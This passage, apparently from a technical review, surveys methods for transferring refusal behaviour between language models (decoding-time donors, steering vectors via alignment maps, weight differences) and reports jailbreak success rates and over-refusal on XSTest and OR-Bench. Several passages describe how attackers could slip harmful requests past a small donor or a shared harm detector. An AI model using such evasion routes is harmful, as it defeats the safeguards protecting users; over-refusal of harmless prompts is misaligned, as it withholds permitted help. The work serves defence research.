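So far this is a native defence, since donor and recipient are the same model. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues tested transfer by training one "universal" donor from Vicuna-7B, using data from several models, and applying it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. Averaged over four attacks, Guanaco's attack success rate was 92% with no defence, 9% with its own donor and 10% with the universal one, a recovered share of 99%. Llama-2's average fell from 15.5% to 1% with its own donor and 0.5% with the universal one. All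 three models belong to the Llama family and split text into the same tokens, so this case is about as favourable as the exchange of intentions between the two Vicunas.

The absolute rates look better than they are because the judge searched for refusal phrases, which SafeDecoding makes more likely. The researchers report that the model first refused and then complied in 31 of 250 responses, which they call rare, though it is about one in eight. A phrase-based judge would count these responses as failed attacks.

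GPT-4's harm scores, which run from 1 (harmless) to 5, show that the attack success rate missed some harmful answers. Under the DeepInception attack, Guanaco with its own donor had an attack success rate of 2% but a mean harm score of 2.54. If the other 98% of answers had been harmless, the mean could not have exceeded 1.08. With the transferred donor, both results were slightly worse, at 6% and 2.86. Averaged over the four attacks, however, the harm scores also give a recovered share of 99%, so Guanaco's remaining weakness comes mostly from the method and very little from the transfer.

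### Correcting only uncertain words

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) intervenes when the recipient model is unsure. A large pretrained model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small chat model then supplies one word, and the large model continues from there. The method is based on the finding that chat training changes a model's choice of token mostly where the pretrained model was unsure. A threshold of 0.5 would catch over 80% of the positions where the choice changes while flagging only 11% of all tokens.

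The small model writes about a tenth of the answer, mostly openings and connecting words. With Llama-2-7B-Chat nudging the pretrained 70B model, the average over 11 ability tests was 57.9%, against 56.7% for the native 70B chat model. Gemma-2-27B, nudged by the 2B chat model, averaged 70.3%, against 74.4% for its native chat version. Nudging added about 15% to Llama's running time. Fei and colleagues also report that Nudging was 18.6 times as fast as proxy-tuning, but they ran both methods through repeated API calls without storing earlier computations, which greatly slows a method that needs three models at every token. Liu and colleagues' slowdown of 1.5 to 2.4 times is therefore a better guide to proxy-tuning's speed.

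GPT-4o rated nudged models much higher than pretrained ones on safety-critical instructions, and about as high as native chat models. These were plain instructions, and jailbreaks may defeat the trigger. Xu and colleagues found that "Sure" had a dominant probability when Vicuna was under a suffix attack. If a recipient is confident about complying, its confidence stays above the threshold, so the small model would not intervene at the word that matters most. Nudging is better suited to pretrained models that have not learned when to refuse than to chat models under attack.

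### A small donor that watches for disagreement

A two-token correction is nearly useless against an attacker who can supply the first words of the answer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) designed a method for this case in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. Their donor is TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model that they trained to stop and refuse even after a harmful opening. It drafts tokens for a recipient six to twelve times its size, as in speculative decoding. The method tracks the match ratio, which is the share of drafted tokens that pass checking in each group of seven.

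On harmless requests the two models mostly agree. On jailbreaks the recipient tends to comply while TinyLlama tends to refuse, so the ratio falls. The method mixes their probabilities as

$$P(w) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{recipient}}(w) + \alpha\,p_{\text{donor}}(w).$$

While agreement between the two models is high, $\alpha$ starts at 0.3 for the Llama-2 recipients, and the candidates are tokens that both models rank highly. If these include none of the recipient's top choices, the method uses the recipient's own list. When agreement drops, $\alpha$ rises to 0.8 and tokens that either model ranks highly become candidates, so TinyLlama largely determines the output.

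The main test used 330 harmful instructions with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer already written. The table gives the ASR in per cent, as judged by the model Qwen-max. "Native" means that the recipient itself was given the same training against harmful openings.

| Recipient | Defence | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
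| | SafeDecoding | 33.9 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
| | Native | 1.2 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| | TinyLlama donor | 3.6 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | None | 25.2 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| | SafeDecoding | 25.2 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| | TinyLlama donor | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 68.2 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| | SafeDecoding | 64.6 | 68.8 | 65.2 |
| | Native | 20.6 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| | TinyLlama donor | 10.9 | 10.3 | 14.6 |

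SafeDecoding had almost no effect here. With the small donor, the recovered share was 92% to 101% on Llama-2-7B and 120% to 139% on Vicuna, so borrowing the safety behaviour protected Vicuna better than training Vicuna directly. This is the strongest result in this family of methods, because the donor was much smaller and the result was compared with a native defence. However, it covers only one kind of attack, which the donor's training targeted. Against GCG, PAIR and DeepInception, the method did slightly worse on Vicuna than native training or SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's.

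Over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 20.0% to 20.8% for Llama-2-7B, while native training raised it to 29.6%. The GSM8K score fell from 15.9 to 13.7 for the 7B Llama and from 32.3 to 26.5 for the 13B. The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which normally measures word overlap, so these figures may not be percentages of correct solutions. Generation took 8% to 29% less time than with the undefended recipient. That comparison slightly overstates the defence's speed advantage, since an operator could also speed up the undefended model with an ordinary drafter.

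The fall in mathematics makes sense because the formula subtracts nothing from the small model's predictions. Proxy-tuning subtracts the predictions of the small model's untrained version, which removes much of what the model was like before training. Wang and colleagues mix in TinyLlama's predictions whole, including its weakness at mathematics. Using TinyLlama as the donor in SafeDecoding and correcting throughout the answer failed for the same reason. A correction strong enough to protect the 13B model badly damaged its mathematics, and a weaker one gave too little protection. Switching between two modes reduces the problem, but the weaker model could still end up answering a hard, harmless question on which the models disagree.

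*SafeSpec* (2026) also builds safety into speculative decoding. It adds a small component that assesses the safety of the drafted tokens in the same pass that checks their quality. The paper reports much lower attack success rates across several model families while keeping the speedup on harmless requests.

### When the small model misreads the request

All these corrections require the donor to recognise a harmful request. Suppose a request is disguised so that the small trained model in the earlier example scores "Sure" and "Sorry" just as its untrained version does. The difference between the two models' scores is then zero, and the probability of "Sorry" stays at 12%. The match ratio also fails, because both models comply and their predictions match. As with a small guard model, an adaptive attacker could look for harmful requests that the recipient understands but the donor doesn't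 recognise as harmful.

The opposite mistake causes over-refusal. The sum doesn't depend on which model is right, so if the donor misclassifies a harmless chemistry question as harmful, the recipient becomes more likely to refuse, even if it classified the question correctly.

None of the experiments above separates these errors from other failures, but Fei and colleagues provide a rough measure of how well small chat models substitute for large ones on ordinary instructions. At positions that chat training affects, the large Llama-2 chat model's first choice was among the small model's top three choices about 70% of the time. For OLMo, a family of open models, the figure was only 47%, although the larger model had just 7 billion parameters.

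### Hidden scores

Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, but the API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written reply. They could therefore test only multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. Using a 7B donor model trained on recent news articles, they raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about current events from 54.2% to 56.5%.

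This shows that a small open model can correct a large closed one, but a refusal takes more than one token. Five scores might sometimes be enough for the opening word, because "Sorry" often stays near the top of the list.

### Bridging different vocabularies

Adding models' scores makes sense only if the scores belong to the same tokens. If one model has a single token for "Sorry" and another builds the word from "S" and "orry", their scores for it can't be paired and added. Proxy-tuning and Wang and colleagues' method therefore require the donor and recipient to share a vocabulary, though the two can come from different families. A developer without a matching donor could train a small one with the recipient's vocabulary. Liu and colleagues point out that even closed models often have public tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

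Nudging avoids the problem by exchanging words instead of scores. The small model contributes text up to the next space, and the large model splits that text into its own tokens. Nudging with Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the pretrained Gemma-2-27B's GSM8K score from 6.7% to 65.3%, compared with 25.5% for the small model alone. OLMo-7B's chat version raised it to 43.3%, so the gain depended heavily on the choice of small model. These cross-family tests covered mathematics and general knowledge but did not measure safety.

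Another remedy is to translate every model's predictions into bytes, the units that computers use to store text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, a 2025 paper, does this for proxy-tuning. The probability of the next byte $b$ after a text $x$ follows from the total probability of all continuations that begin with it:

$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{text begins with } xb)}{P(\text{text begins with } x)}.$$

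In another invented example, a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.3, "So" 0.1 and "Sure" 0.4, and nothing else it might write begins with "S". The first byte is then "S" with probability 0.8. After "S", "o" and "u" each have a probability of 0.4/0.8, or 50%. A second model may split these words differently, but it also produces probabilities for "o" and "u", so the logit-difference rule works again and adjusts the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry" at their second letter.

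*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* used the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo2-1B to correct the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. The combination consistently outperformed both Llama alone and the small tuned model. The difference between the two OLMo2 models reflects everything the small one learned from tuning, so this result shows that the effects of tuning can transfer in general, but is only indirect evidence that refusal does.

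## Carrying a refusal direction from one model's activations to another's

Activations are harder to translate between models than vocabularies, which a program can match because they spell out the same words. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a vector of several thousand numbers, and nothing in training makes the 300th number mean the same thing in two different models. The arrangement of the vectors may still be similar, with harmful requests separated from harmless ones in a corresponding direction in both models. If so, a developer could measure that direction in a donor, find its counterpart in the recipient and push the recipient's activations along it.

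### What adding a direction does

Let $h(x)$ be a model's activation at a chosen layer after it has read the request $x$. For a set $P$ of harmful requests and a set $N$ of harmless ones, the refusal direction is the difference of the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x).$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next, such as topic and length, and leaves mainly what separates the two groups. To strengthen refusal, the operator scales $r$ to length 1, calls the result $\hat r$, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

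$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat r.$$

Adding $\alpha \hat r$ to the activation raises its component along $\hat r$ by $\alpha$ and leaves everything at right angles to $\hat r$ unchanged. Later layers then receive an activation closer to the one a plainly harmful request would have produced, which makes a refusal more likely.

The two groups usually differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them. The direction $r$ therefore mixes the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues distinguished, and one could transfer better than the other.

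### Copying between models of equal width

The simplest transfer takes the donor's vector and adds it to the recipient as it is, which is possible only if both models have vectors of the same length. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tried this with Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), a method that builds the push into the model's weights so that nobody has to intervene at run time. It changes every matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output:

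$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat r\,\bar w^{\top},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $z$, the matrix now produces its old output $Wz$ plus $\alpha(\bar w \cdot z)\,\hat r$. The factor $\bar w \cdot z$ is just the average of the numbers in $Wz$, so the size of the push varies from token to token, and in principle it can even change sign.

ROSI works well as a defence for how little it requires when the refusal direction comes from the same model. Using a direction computed from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, it cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts on Qwen2.5-7B from 90.7% to 36.7%. The model still complied with 99% of ordinary harmless instructions, down from 100%.

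Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have the same width, so Abu Shairah and colleagues could test transfer by swapping the two models' vectors. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. The WildGuardTest columns give it for the whole test set, for the disguised prompts and for the plain prompts.

| Model | Vector from | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest, all | Disguised | Plain | WildJailbreak |
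|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 32.3 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 24.0 | 2.4 | 81.2 |
| | 14B | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 43.9 |
| | 32B | 5.0 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 42.0 | 18.4 | 14.8 | 28.2 | 3.9 | 83.3 |
| | 32B | 21.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 2.7 | 72.6 |
| | 14B | 28.7 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 2.9 | 76.9 |

The 14B model was as safe on DAN with the larger model's vector as with its own, and safer on the other five measures. The transferred vector gave it 100% to 125% of the benefit of its own vector. The 32B model did better with its own vector on all six measures, and the transferred vector gave it 60% to 95% of that benefit.

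Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a better and more distinct representation of safety. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because the 32B model's vector lowered WildJailbreak's success rate by only 10.7 points on the 32B model itself, while the 14B model improved a lot with either vector. Perhaps the 14B model is simply easier to steer.

It is surprising that copying worked at all. If the two models' coordinates were unrelated, the donor's vector would be a random direction for the recipient. Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 coordinates, and two random directions in that many dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or 0.014, so they are practically perpendicular. Either the two Qwen models share much of their coordinate system, for reasons the experiment doesn't identify, or part of the benefit would come from applying any vector in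 the same way. Testing a random vector in the same update would have distinguished between these explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

It also doesn't measure over-refusal. The 32B vector changed the 14B model's scores on six general benchmarks by at most 2.1 points, but multiple-choice tests don't show whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests.

A 2025 study by Shnaidman and colleagues, however, showed that a refusal direction does not transfer without a map between the two models' activation spaces, according to *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026). The 2025 study concerned masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

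### Fitting a map on harmless text

An alignment map is a function that takes a donor model's activation for some text and predicts the recipient's activation for the same text. The two models can have different widths. Several groups had already fitted such maps between language models. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) credit Huang and colleagues with transferring steering vectors between models using linear maps, and Bello and colleagues with a similar result within model families. They also credit Alan Chen and colleagues with transferring probes and other learned features. They say the work closest to their own is by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who learned maps for interventions on refusal and on backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour).

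The procedure of Poppi and colleagues is worth following in detail, because the recipient never processes a harmful prompt while the map is being fitted. Write $h_s(x)$ and $h_t(x)$ for the final-layer activations of donor and recipient on a text $x$, averaged over its tokens. The donor reads 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safely ($x_i^+$) and one not ($x_i^-$). In one pair, a man lies still on a pavement at night, and in its unsafe twin a bloodied corpse does. The average difference is the safety direction:

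$$v_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_s(x_i^+) - h_s(x_i^-)\right].$$

The researchers then run both models on the anchor prompts, about 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia and image-caption collections. They subtract each model's average activation over the anchors from each of its activations. This removes any constant offset between the two models and leaves only the positions of the texts relative to one another. The centred vectors become the columns of two matrices, $H_s$ and $H_t$, with column $j$ in both corresponding to the same text.

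The most restricted map is orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect the donor's space but cannot stretch it. The best such map solves what mathematicians call the Procrustes problem:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert R H_s - H_t \rVert, \qquad R = UV^{\top} \;\text{ where }\; H_t H_s^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting any matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. Dropping the stretch $\Sigma$ leaves the rotation that best matches the anchors. If the models differ in width, $R$ is rectangular and preserves lengths only as far as the smaller space allows. Ridge regression is more flexible, because it can also stretch some directions and shrink others:

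$$W = \arg\min_{W}\; \lVert W H_s - H_t\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ discourages extreme values. The researchers also tried a small neural network as a map, with results close to those of ridge regression.

A map fitted to anchors may shrink or lengthen the safety direction arbitrarily, so the procedure keeps only the direction of the mapped vector and sets its length separately. It compares the typical size of the centred anchor activations in the two models:

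$$\beta = \frac{\text{median}_j\,\lVert h_{t,j}\rVert}{\text{median}_j\,\lVert h_{s,j}\rVert}, \qquad v_t = \beta\,\lVert v_s\rVert\,\frac{Rv_s}{\lVert Rv_s\rVert},$$

with $W$ in place of $R$ for the ridge map. When the recipient is in use, the operator adds $\alpha v_t$ to the activation of every token. Without the rescaling, the borrowed direction still reduced unsafe images in the paper's tests, but by less and less predictably.

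A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows each step. Suppose that a donor's centred activations on four anchors are $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and that the recipient's are $(0,6)$, $(0,-6)$, $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$. The recipient has the same arrangement, turned by 90 degrees and three times as large. The calculation gives

$$H_t H_s^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -6 \\ 24 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

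which is exactly a quarter turn. If the donor's safety direction is $(2,0)$, copying it directly would push the recipient at right angles to where it should go. The map turns it into $(0,2)$. The median anchor length is 1.5 in the donor and 4.5 in the recipient, so $\beta = 3$ and the final vector is $(0,6)$. No harmful text entered the calculation on the recipient's side.

### Image and video generators as recipients

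Poppi and colleagues took directions from three language models and applied them to the text encoders of image and video generators. The text encoder turns the user's prompt into vectors for the generator. The table gives the percentage of 4,703 risky prompts that produced an image flagged by at least one of two detectors, with Llama-3.1-8B as the donor. "Native" means a direction computed in the recipient from the same kind of safe and unsafe pairs.

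| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 28.6 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Random | 28.1 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| Native | 8.5 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| Transferred, ridge map | 11.0 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| Transferred, rotation | 3.8 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 0.2 |

With the ridge map, the recovered share was between 85% and 96%, and image quality was about the same as with the native direction. On 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a collection of attacks on image generators, the recovered share was between 90% and 99%.

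The rotation seems to do better still, with recovered shares of 121% to 142% on the main test, but part of this comes from damage to the pictures, since a picture that no longer shows much is unlikely to be flagged. On Z-Image-Turbo, the rotation almost eliminated unsafe images, but FID, a measure of how far a set of images differs from a reference set, rose from 31.7 to 73.5. Lower FID is better, and the native direction gave 42.1. The damage could arise because a rotation may push the encoder in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, whereas a ridge map tends to produce vectors along which ordinary text varies.

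The random vector shows how much such damage can improve safety without any safety content. It did almost nothing on the two Flux models, but on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo it delivered 73% and 62% of the native benefit, while making the images match their captions much less well. The ridge-mapped direction was safer than the random one on both of these models and harmed the images less, so its content matters there, though a good deal less than the recovered shares alone suggest.

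Larger donor models gave no clear advantage, unlike in the Qwen experiment. On Flux1-Schnell, directions from Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x7B left more unsafe images than directions from smaller models in the same families, but they also reduced image quality less. Directions from the 9B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5 performed similarly. Poppi and colleagues suggest that large models may spread safety-related distinctions over more dimensions, so a single average direction captures less of them.

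The main limitation for chat models is that none of these recipients can refuse. The vector $v_s$ points from unsafe meaning to safe meaning, the opposite way from a refusal direction. Adding it makes the described scene milder, whereas adding a refusal direction makes a chat model decline. The experiments are good evidence that different models arrange harmful and harmless meanings in similar ways, but they can't test whether the tendency to refuse also transfers, because a text encoder has no such tendency to measure. Two of the encoders, those of Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, are themselves Qwen language models, so the map does connect two language models in those cases, but these are also the two recipients on which a random vector worked so well.

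### How a map can create what it claims to carry

Most studies of this kind fit the map on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and this can go wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose that a linear map $W$ fits the prompts well, so that $W h_s(x) \approx h_t(x)$ for each of them. Because $W$ is linear, it also carries averages to averages:

$$W r_s = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in P} W h_s(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in N} W h_s(x) \;\approx\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in P} h_t(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in N} h_t(x) = r_t.$$

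If the map has enough freedom to fit every $h_t(x)$, the mapped direction will be the recipient's own refusal direction, even if the two models have nothing in common and each $h_t(x)$ is a list of random numbers. The donor then contributes nothing, and the experimenter has only computed that direction indirectly. A linear map between models with 4,096 coordinates can fit any set of up to 4,096 prompts exactly, provided that the donor's activations on them are linearly independent. The ridge penalty limits this freedom without removing it.

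Bosco and Srinivasan designed their experiments to find out whether a transformer's refusal direction also exists in models with other architectures. A transformer relies on attention, while a state-space model such as Falcon-Mamba-7B keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every token. RWKV-6 uses another kind of recurrence, and Zamba2-7B combines a state-space design with attention.

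Their main safeguard is to use only a rotation. A rotation preserves every length and angle, so it can fit the recipient's activations only if the prompts' activations form nearly the same shape in both models, which random activations would not. The researchers argue that a rotation therefore cannot create a direction that wasn't already there. This is slightly overstated, because a rotation can turn any single direction into any other. If the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is the largest difference in both models, a rotation could line up the two gaps even if nothing else corresponded.

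The researchers also trained a linear harm probe on the donor's activations, rotated it into the recipient and measured its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). From Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba, the rotated probe scored 1.00 on prompts with closely matched wording, as did the recipient's own probe. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, with different prompts going into the two models, the score fell to 0.33. The result therefore depends on the pairing, but this test doesn't show whether individual prompts must match or only their harmful or harmless category. Telling these apart would require shuffling the pairs within each category.

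They also held out each of eight harm categories in turn, because a map that had only memorised the harms it was fitted on should fail on a new one. The rotated probe and the recipient's own probe both averaged 0.95 and did worse on the same categories. On the hardest category, they scored 0.75 and 0.78 respectively. The rotated probe also scored higher than a control with shuffled categories every time, for both transformer donors.

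Bosco and Srinivasan take the close match between the two probes as evidence that the map did not just recover the recipient's own direction. That inference seems backwards, since a recovered direction would match the recipient's own probe perfectly. The results on held-out categories do establish that the alignment extends to harms not used to fit it.

An experiment with scarce labels provides more convincing evidence. The researchers used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts on the recipient's side, either to compute a direction in Falcon-Mamba directly or to fit a map that carried over Llama's direction, which came from plentiful data. If the map could only rebuild the native direction, the two methods should do equally well. But the carried direction did better at every budget when tested on a category of harm absent from the data used for either method. With the threshold set to flag 5%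 of harmless prompts, it caught 74.2% of the harmful ones, against 62.8% for the direction computed from the same few labels. The carried direction must therefore have included information from Llama that the Falcon-Mamba labels did not provide. The advantage disappeared on familiar kinds of harm, where both methods were already near perfect.

A refusal direction should affect behaviour as well as detect harm. To test whether a carried direction does so, the researchers ran interventions that weaken refusal and compared its effect with that of a random donor direction sent through the same map. In Falcon-Mamba the carried direction had far more influence than the random one. In RWKV-6 the margin was narrower, and in Zamba2 the effect was clear in the state-space part but not in the attention part. This is good evidence that the direction affects whether the recipients refuse, but it doesn't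 measure how much protection strengthening the direction would add. The control is also somewhat lenient, because the researchers removed any component along the recipient's refusal axis from the random direction.

### Anchor prompts as a shared set of coordinates

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a map altogether. They describe a direction by its similarity to a fixed list of anchor prompts. Let $\hat a_i$ be a model's centred activation on anchor $i$, scaled to length 1. A unit-length direction $v$ in that model then has the coordinates

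$$c_i = \hat a_i \cdot v, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 300.$$

Every model gets 300 coordinates, whatever its width. The researchers average the coordinates of the refusal direction over several donors and rebuild a direction in the recipient as a weighted sum of the recipient's own anchor activations:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{300} c_i\,\hat a_i^{\,\text{new}}.$$

As Kim and Han emphasise, the recipient needs no labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, but 80 of the 300 anchors come from safety benchmarks such as HarmBench. The donors' refusal directions should have high coordinates on the harmful anchors and low or negative ones on the harmless anchors, so the weighted sum is close to a difference of means in the recipient, with labels supplied by the donors. Getting labels from a donor is still useful, but this transfer is weaker evidence of shared geometry than one that uses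 only harmless anchors, such as that of Poppi and colleagues.

The main steering test used Mistral-7B as the recipient and Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models as donors. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 labelled safe, with each direction added at strength 5.

| Test set | No steering | Random | Native | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain requests | 81 | 82 | 89 | 86 |
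| JailbreakBench | 33 | 47 | 54 | 65 |
| XSTest | 86 | 88 | 94 | 100 |

The paper reports gains of 43 and 46 points on the last two sets, which are larger than the table implies because they are measured from a setting that steers against refusal. Measured from an ordinary model, the gains are 32 and 14 points. On JailbreakBench the transferred direction beat the native one, with a recovered share of about 1.5, but a random vector also reached 0.67. On WildJailbreak the transferred direction recovered about 0.6, and the native direction came from the same dataset as the test.

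These figures do not measure over-refusal, because a safe answer to a harmless question and a refusal of it would both count as safe. None of the test sets contains optimised jailbreaks. A different experiment in the paper suggests that pushes of this size can impair a model's other abilities. Adding a random vector lowered Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 64% to 53% at strength 3 and to 14% at strength 5. The researchers did not repeat the mathematics test with the refusal direction.

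The method works with small samples. In detection tests on ten kinds of behaviour, including refusal, 75 anchors worked almost as well as 300, and two donors almost as well as four. The choice of model family mattered far more. In anchor coordinates, the refusal directions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 with one another, where 1 means identical. Gemma's had cosines of 0.23 to 0.30 with the rest. A harm detector trained on the other families reached an AUROC of 0.80 on Gemma, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 when the recipient was one of the other four. Kim and Han treat Gemma as an outlier without explaining why it differs, so a developer with a new model could not tell in advance whether it would resemble Gemma or the other four.

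### Finding the right layer, place and strength

Even with a perfect map between two models, one must choose which donor layer to take the direction from and which recipient layer to add it to. Models differ in depth, and the layers that represent harm most clearly lie at different relative depths. Poppi and colleagues used the donor's last layer and, in the recipient, the layer the image generator reads from. That makes sense for encoders but gives little guidance for chat models, in which the intervention has to act before the answer is determined. ROSI avoids choosing a recipient layer by writing the same vector into every layer. When Abu Shairah and colleagues applied a model's own vector only to the layer it came from, the gains were modest. The gains grew as they edited more layers, until the edit covered 30% to 40% of them.

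Kim and Han chose one layer per model by testing where the families' directions agreed best. The chosen layers ranged from three-eighths of the way up in Llama to six-eighths in Qwen. This technically broke their own rule, because it required labelled examples from the recipient model, which was supposed to be unseen. The leak probably matters little, because using five-eighths of the depth for every model gave almost the same detection scores.

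The point within a layer where a refusal direction is measured can matter as much as the choice of layer. Each layer computes an output, which the model adds to a running total called the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a direction measured in the layer output controlled refusal, while one measured in the residual stream often produced repetitive nonsense. Where they applied the direction made little difference. On Falcon-Mamba, a direction measured in the layer output lowered the success rate of prefix injection, an attack that dictates how the answer must begin, from 98% to 6%, whether they applied it to the layer output or the residual stream. By contrast, ROSI and Kim and Han's method both take their directions from the residual stream in transformers and still get coherent refusals. Bosco and Srinivasan report that residual-stream directions can work within a narrow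 range of low strengths, which may reconcile the findings.

Their tests on jailbroken prompts used each model's own refusal direction, so the results indicate what a perfect transfer could achieve. The system added the direction for the rest of the answer only if a detector flagged the prompt as harmful. On Falcon-Mamba, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 5% for prefix injection, from 87% to 16.5% for fictional framing and from 81.5% to 30% for role-play. Prefix injection also became less successful on Mistral-7B (98% to 14%), RWKV-6 (47.5% to 27.5%) and Zamba2 (31.7% to between 0% and 5%, depending on the site). In a separate test on RWKV-6, attack success fell to 17.5% with the refusal direction but was 82.5% with a random direction of matched size.

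The design needs the detector to limit refusals of harmless prompts. Without it, the same push on Falcon-Mamba stopped just as many attacks but made the model refuse 86% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 12% for the undefended model. With the detector, the model refused 12%, but the detector had been trained on prompts of that kind. The defended model refused 46.3% of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard, an unfamiliar set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

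Strength also needs separate tuning for each recipient. Poppi and colleagues used a lower setting for Z-Image-Turbo than for the other image generators, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that one model's settings fail when applied unchanged to another. Rescaling by the size of the activations gives a reasonable starting point but cannot predict how strongly a given recipient will react.

All this tuning may be unnecessary. Bosco and Srinivasan compared their system with a much simpler one that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires, and the two protected Falcon-Mamba equally well. If that holds generally, the harm detector is the part most worth transferring between models. Cunningham and colleagues' probe is a detector of this type that uses the activations of the model it guards, and an alignment map might reduce the number of labelled examples needed to build one for each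 new model. A refusal direction can only strengthen the recipient's own tendency to refuse, but a fixed refusal, like a guard model's block, doesn't depend on that tendency.

If many models share a detector, they might also share its blind spots. In one adaptive test on a transformer, optimising attacks against the complete system raised their success rate from 3.7% to 15.3% because they evaded the detector. In a similar test on Falcon-Mamba, the detector caught all 100 prompts. Both detectors were native, and nobody in these studies optimised an attack against a donor's detector and then tried it on a recipient that had borrowed it. If the donor's weights are open, an attacker could optimise the attack without any access to the recipient.

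## Adding one model's safety training to another as a difference of weights

Safety training can change every weight in a model, so the weight changes capture more of what the model has learned about harm than a refusal direction, which is a single vector. A developer who has the weights from before and after safety training can subtract the earlier weights from the later ones and add the difference to another model. The recipient needs no further training and runs no slower, but the method works reliably only when both models descend from the same pretrained model.

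### The update and the shared ancestor

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of a pretrained model, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ its weights after safety training and $\theta_R$ the weights of the recipient. The update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_R + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_0).$$

The part in brackets is the weight difference, which papers often call a task vector, and $\alpha$ is the strength factor. The logit-difference rule subtracts two models' scores in the same way, but has to do so at every token. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the pretrained model, 0.47 after safety training, and 0.56 in a recipient fine-tuned on medical texts. At full strength ($\alpha = 1$), the recipient's new value is 0.56 − 0.03 = 0.53.

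The reason to expect this to work is that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly. If the recipient was also fine-tuned from $\theta_0$, its weights are $\theta_0 + \tau_R$, where $\tau_R$ is what it learned from its own task. Writing $\tau_{\text{safe}}$ for the safety difference, the output $f$ on a text $x$ is roughly

$$f(x;\,\theta_0 + \tau_R + \alpha\tau_{\text{safe}}) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \tau_R \cdot \nabla f + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{safe}} \cdot \nabla f,$$

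where $\nabla f$ holds the sensitivity of the output to each weight at $\theta_0$. In this approximation, the effects of the two kinds of training simply add up. With larger changes, they begin to interfere with each other.

The approximation also assumes that a given weight has the same function in both models. A network with two hidden units shows how this assumption can fail. Unit 1 outputs 1 if a text is harmful, unit 2 outputs 1 if it contains a request, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The network multiplies these outputs by the weights $(1, -1)$, adds the results and refuses if the total is above zero. Safety training changes the weights to $(3, -1)$, so the weight difference is $(2, 0)$.

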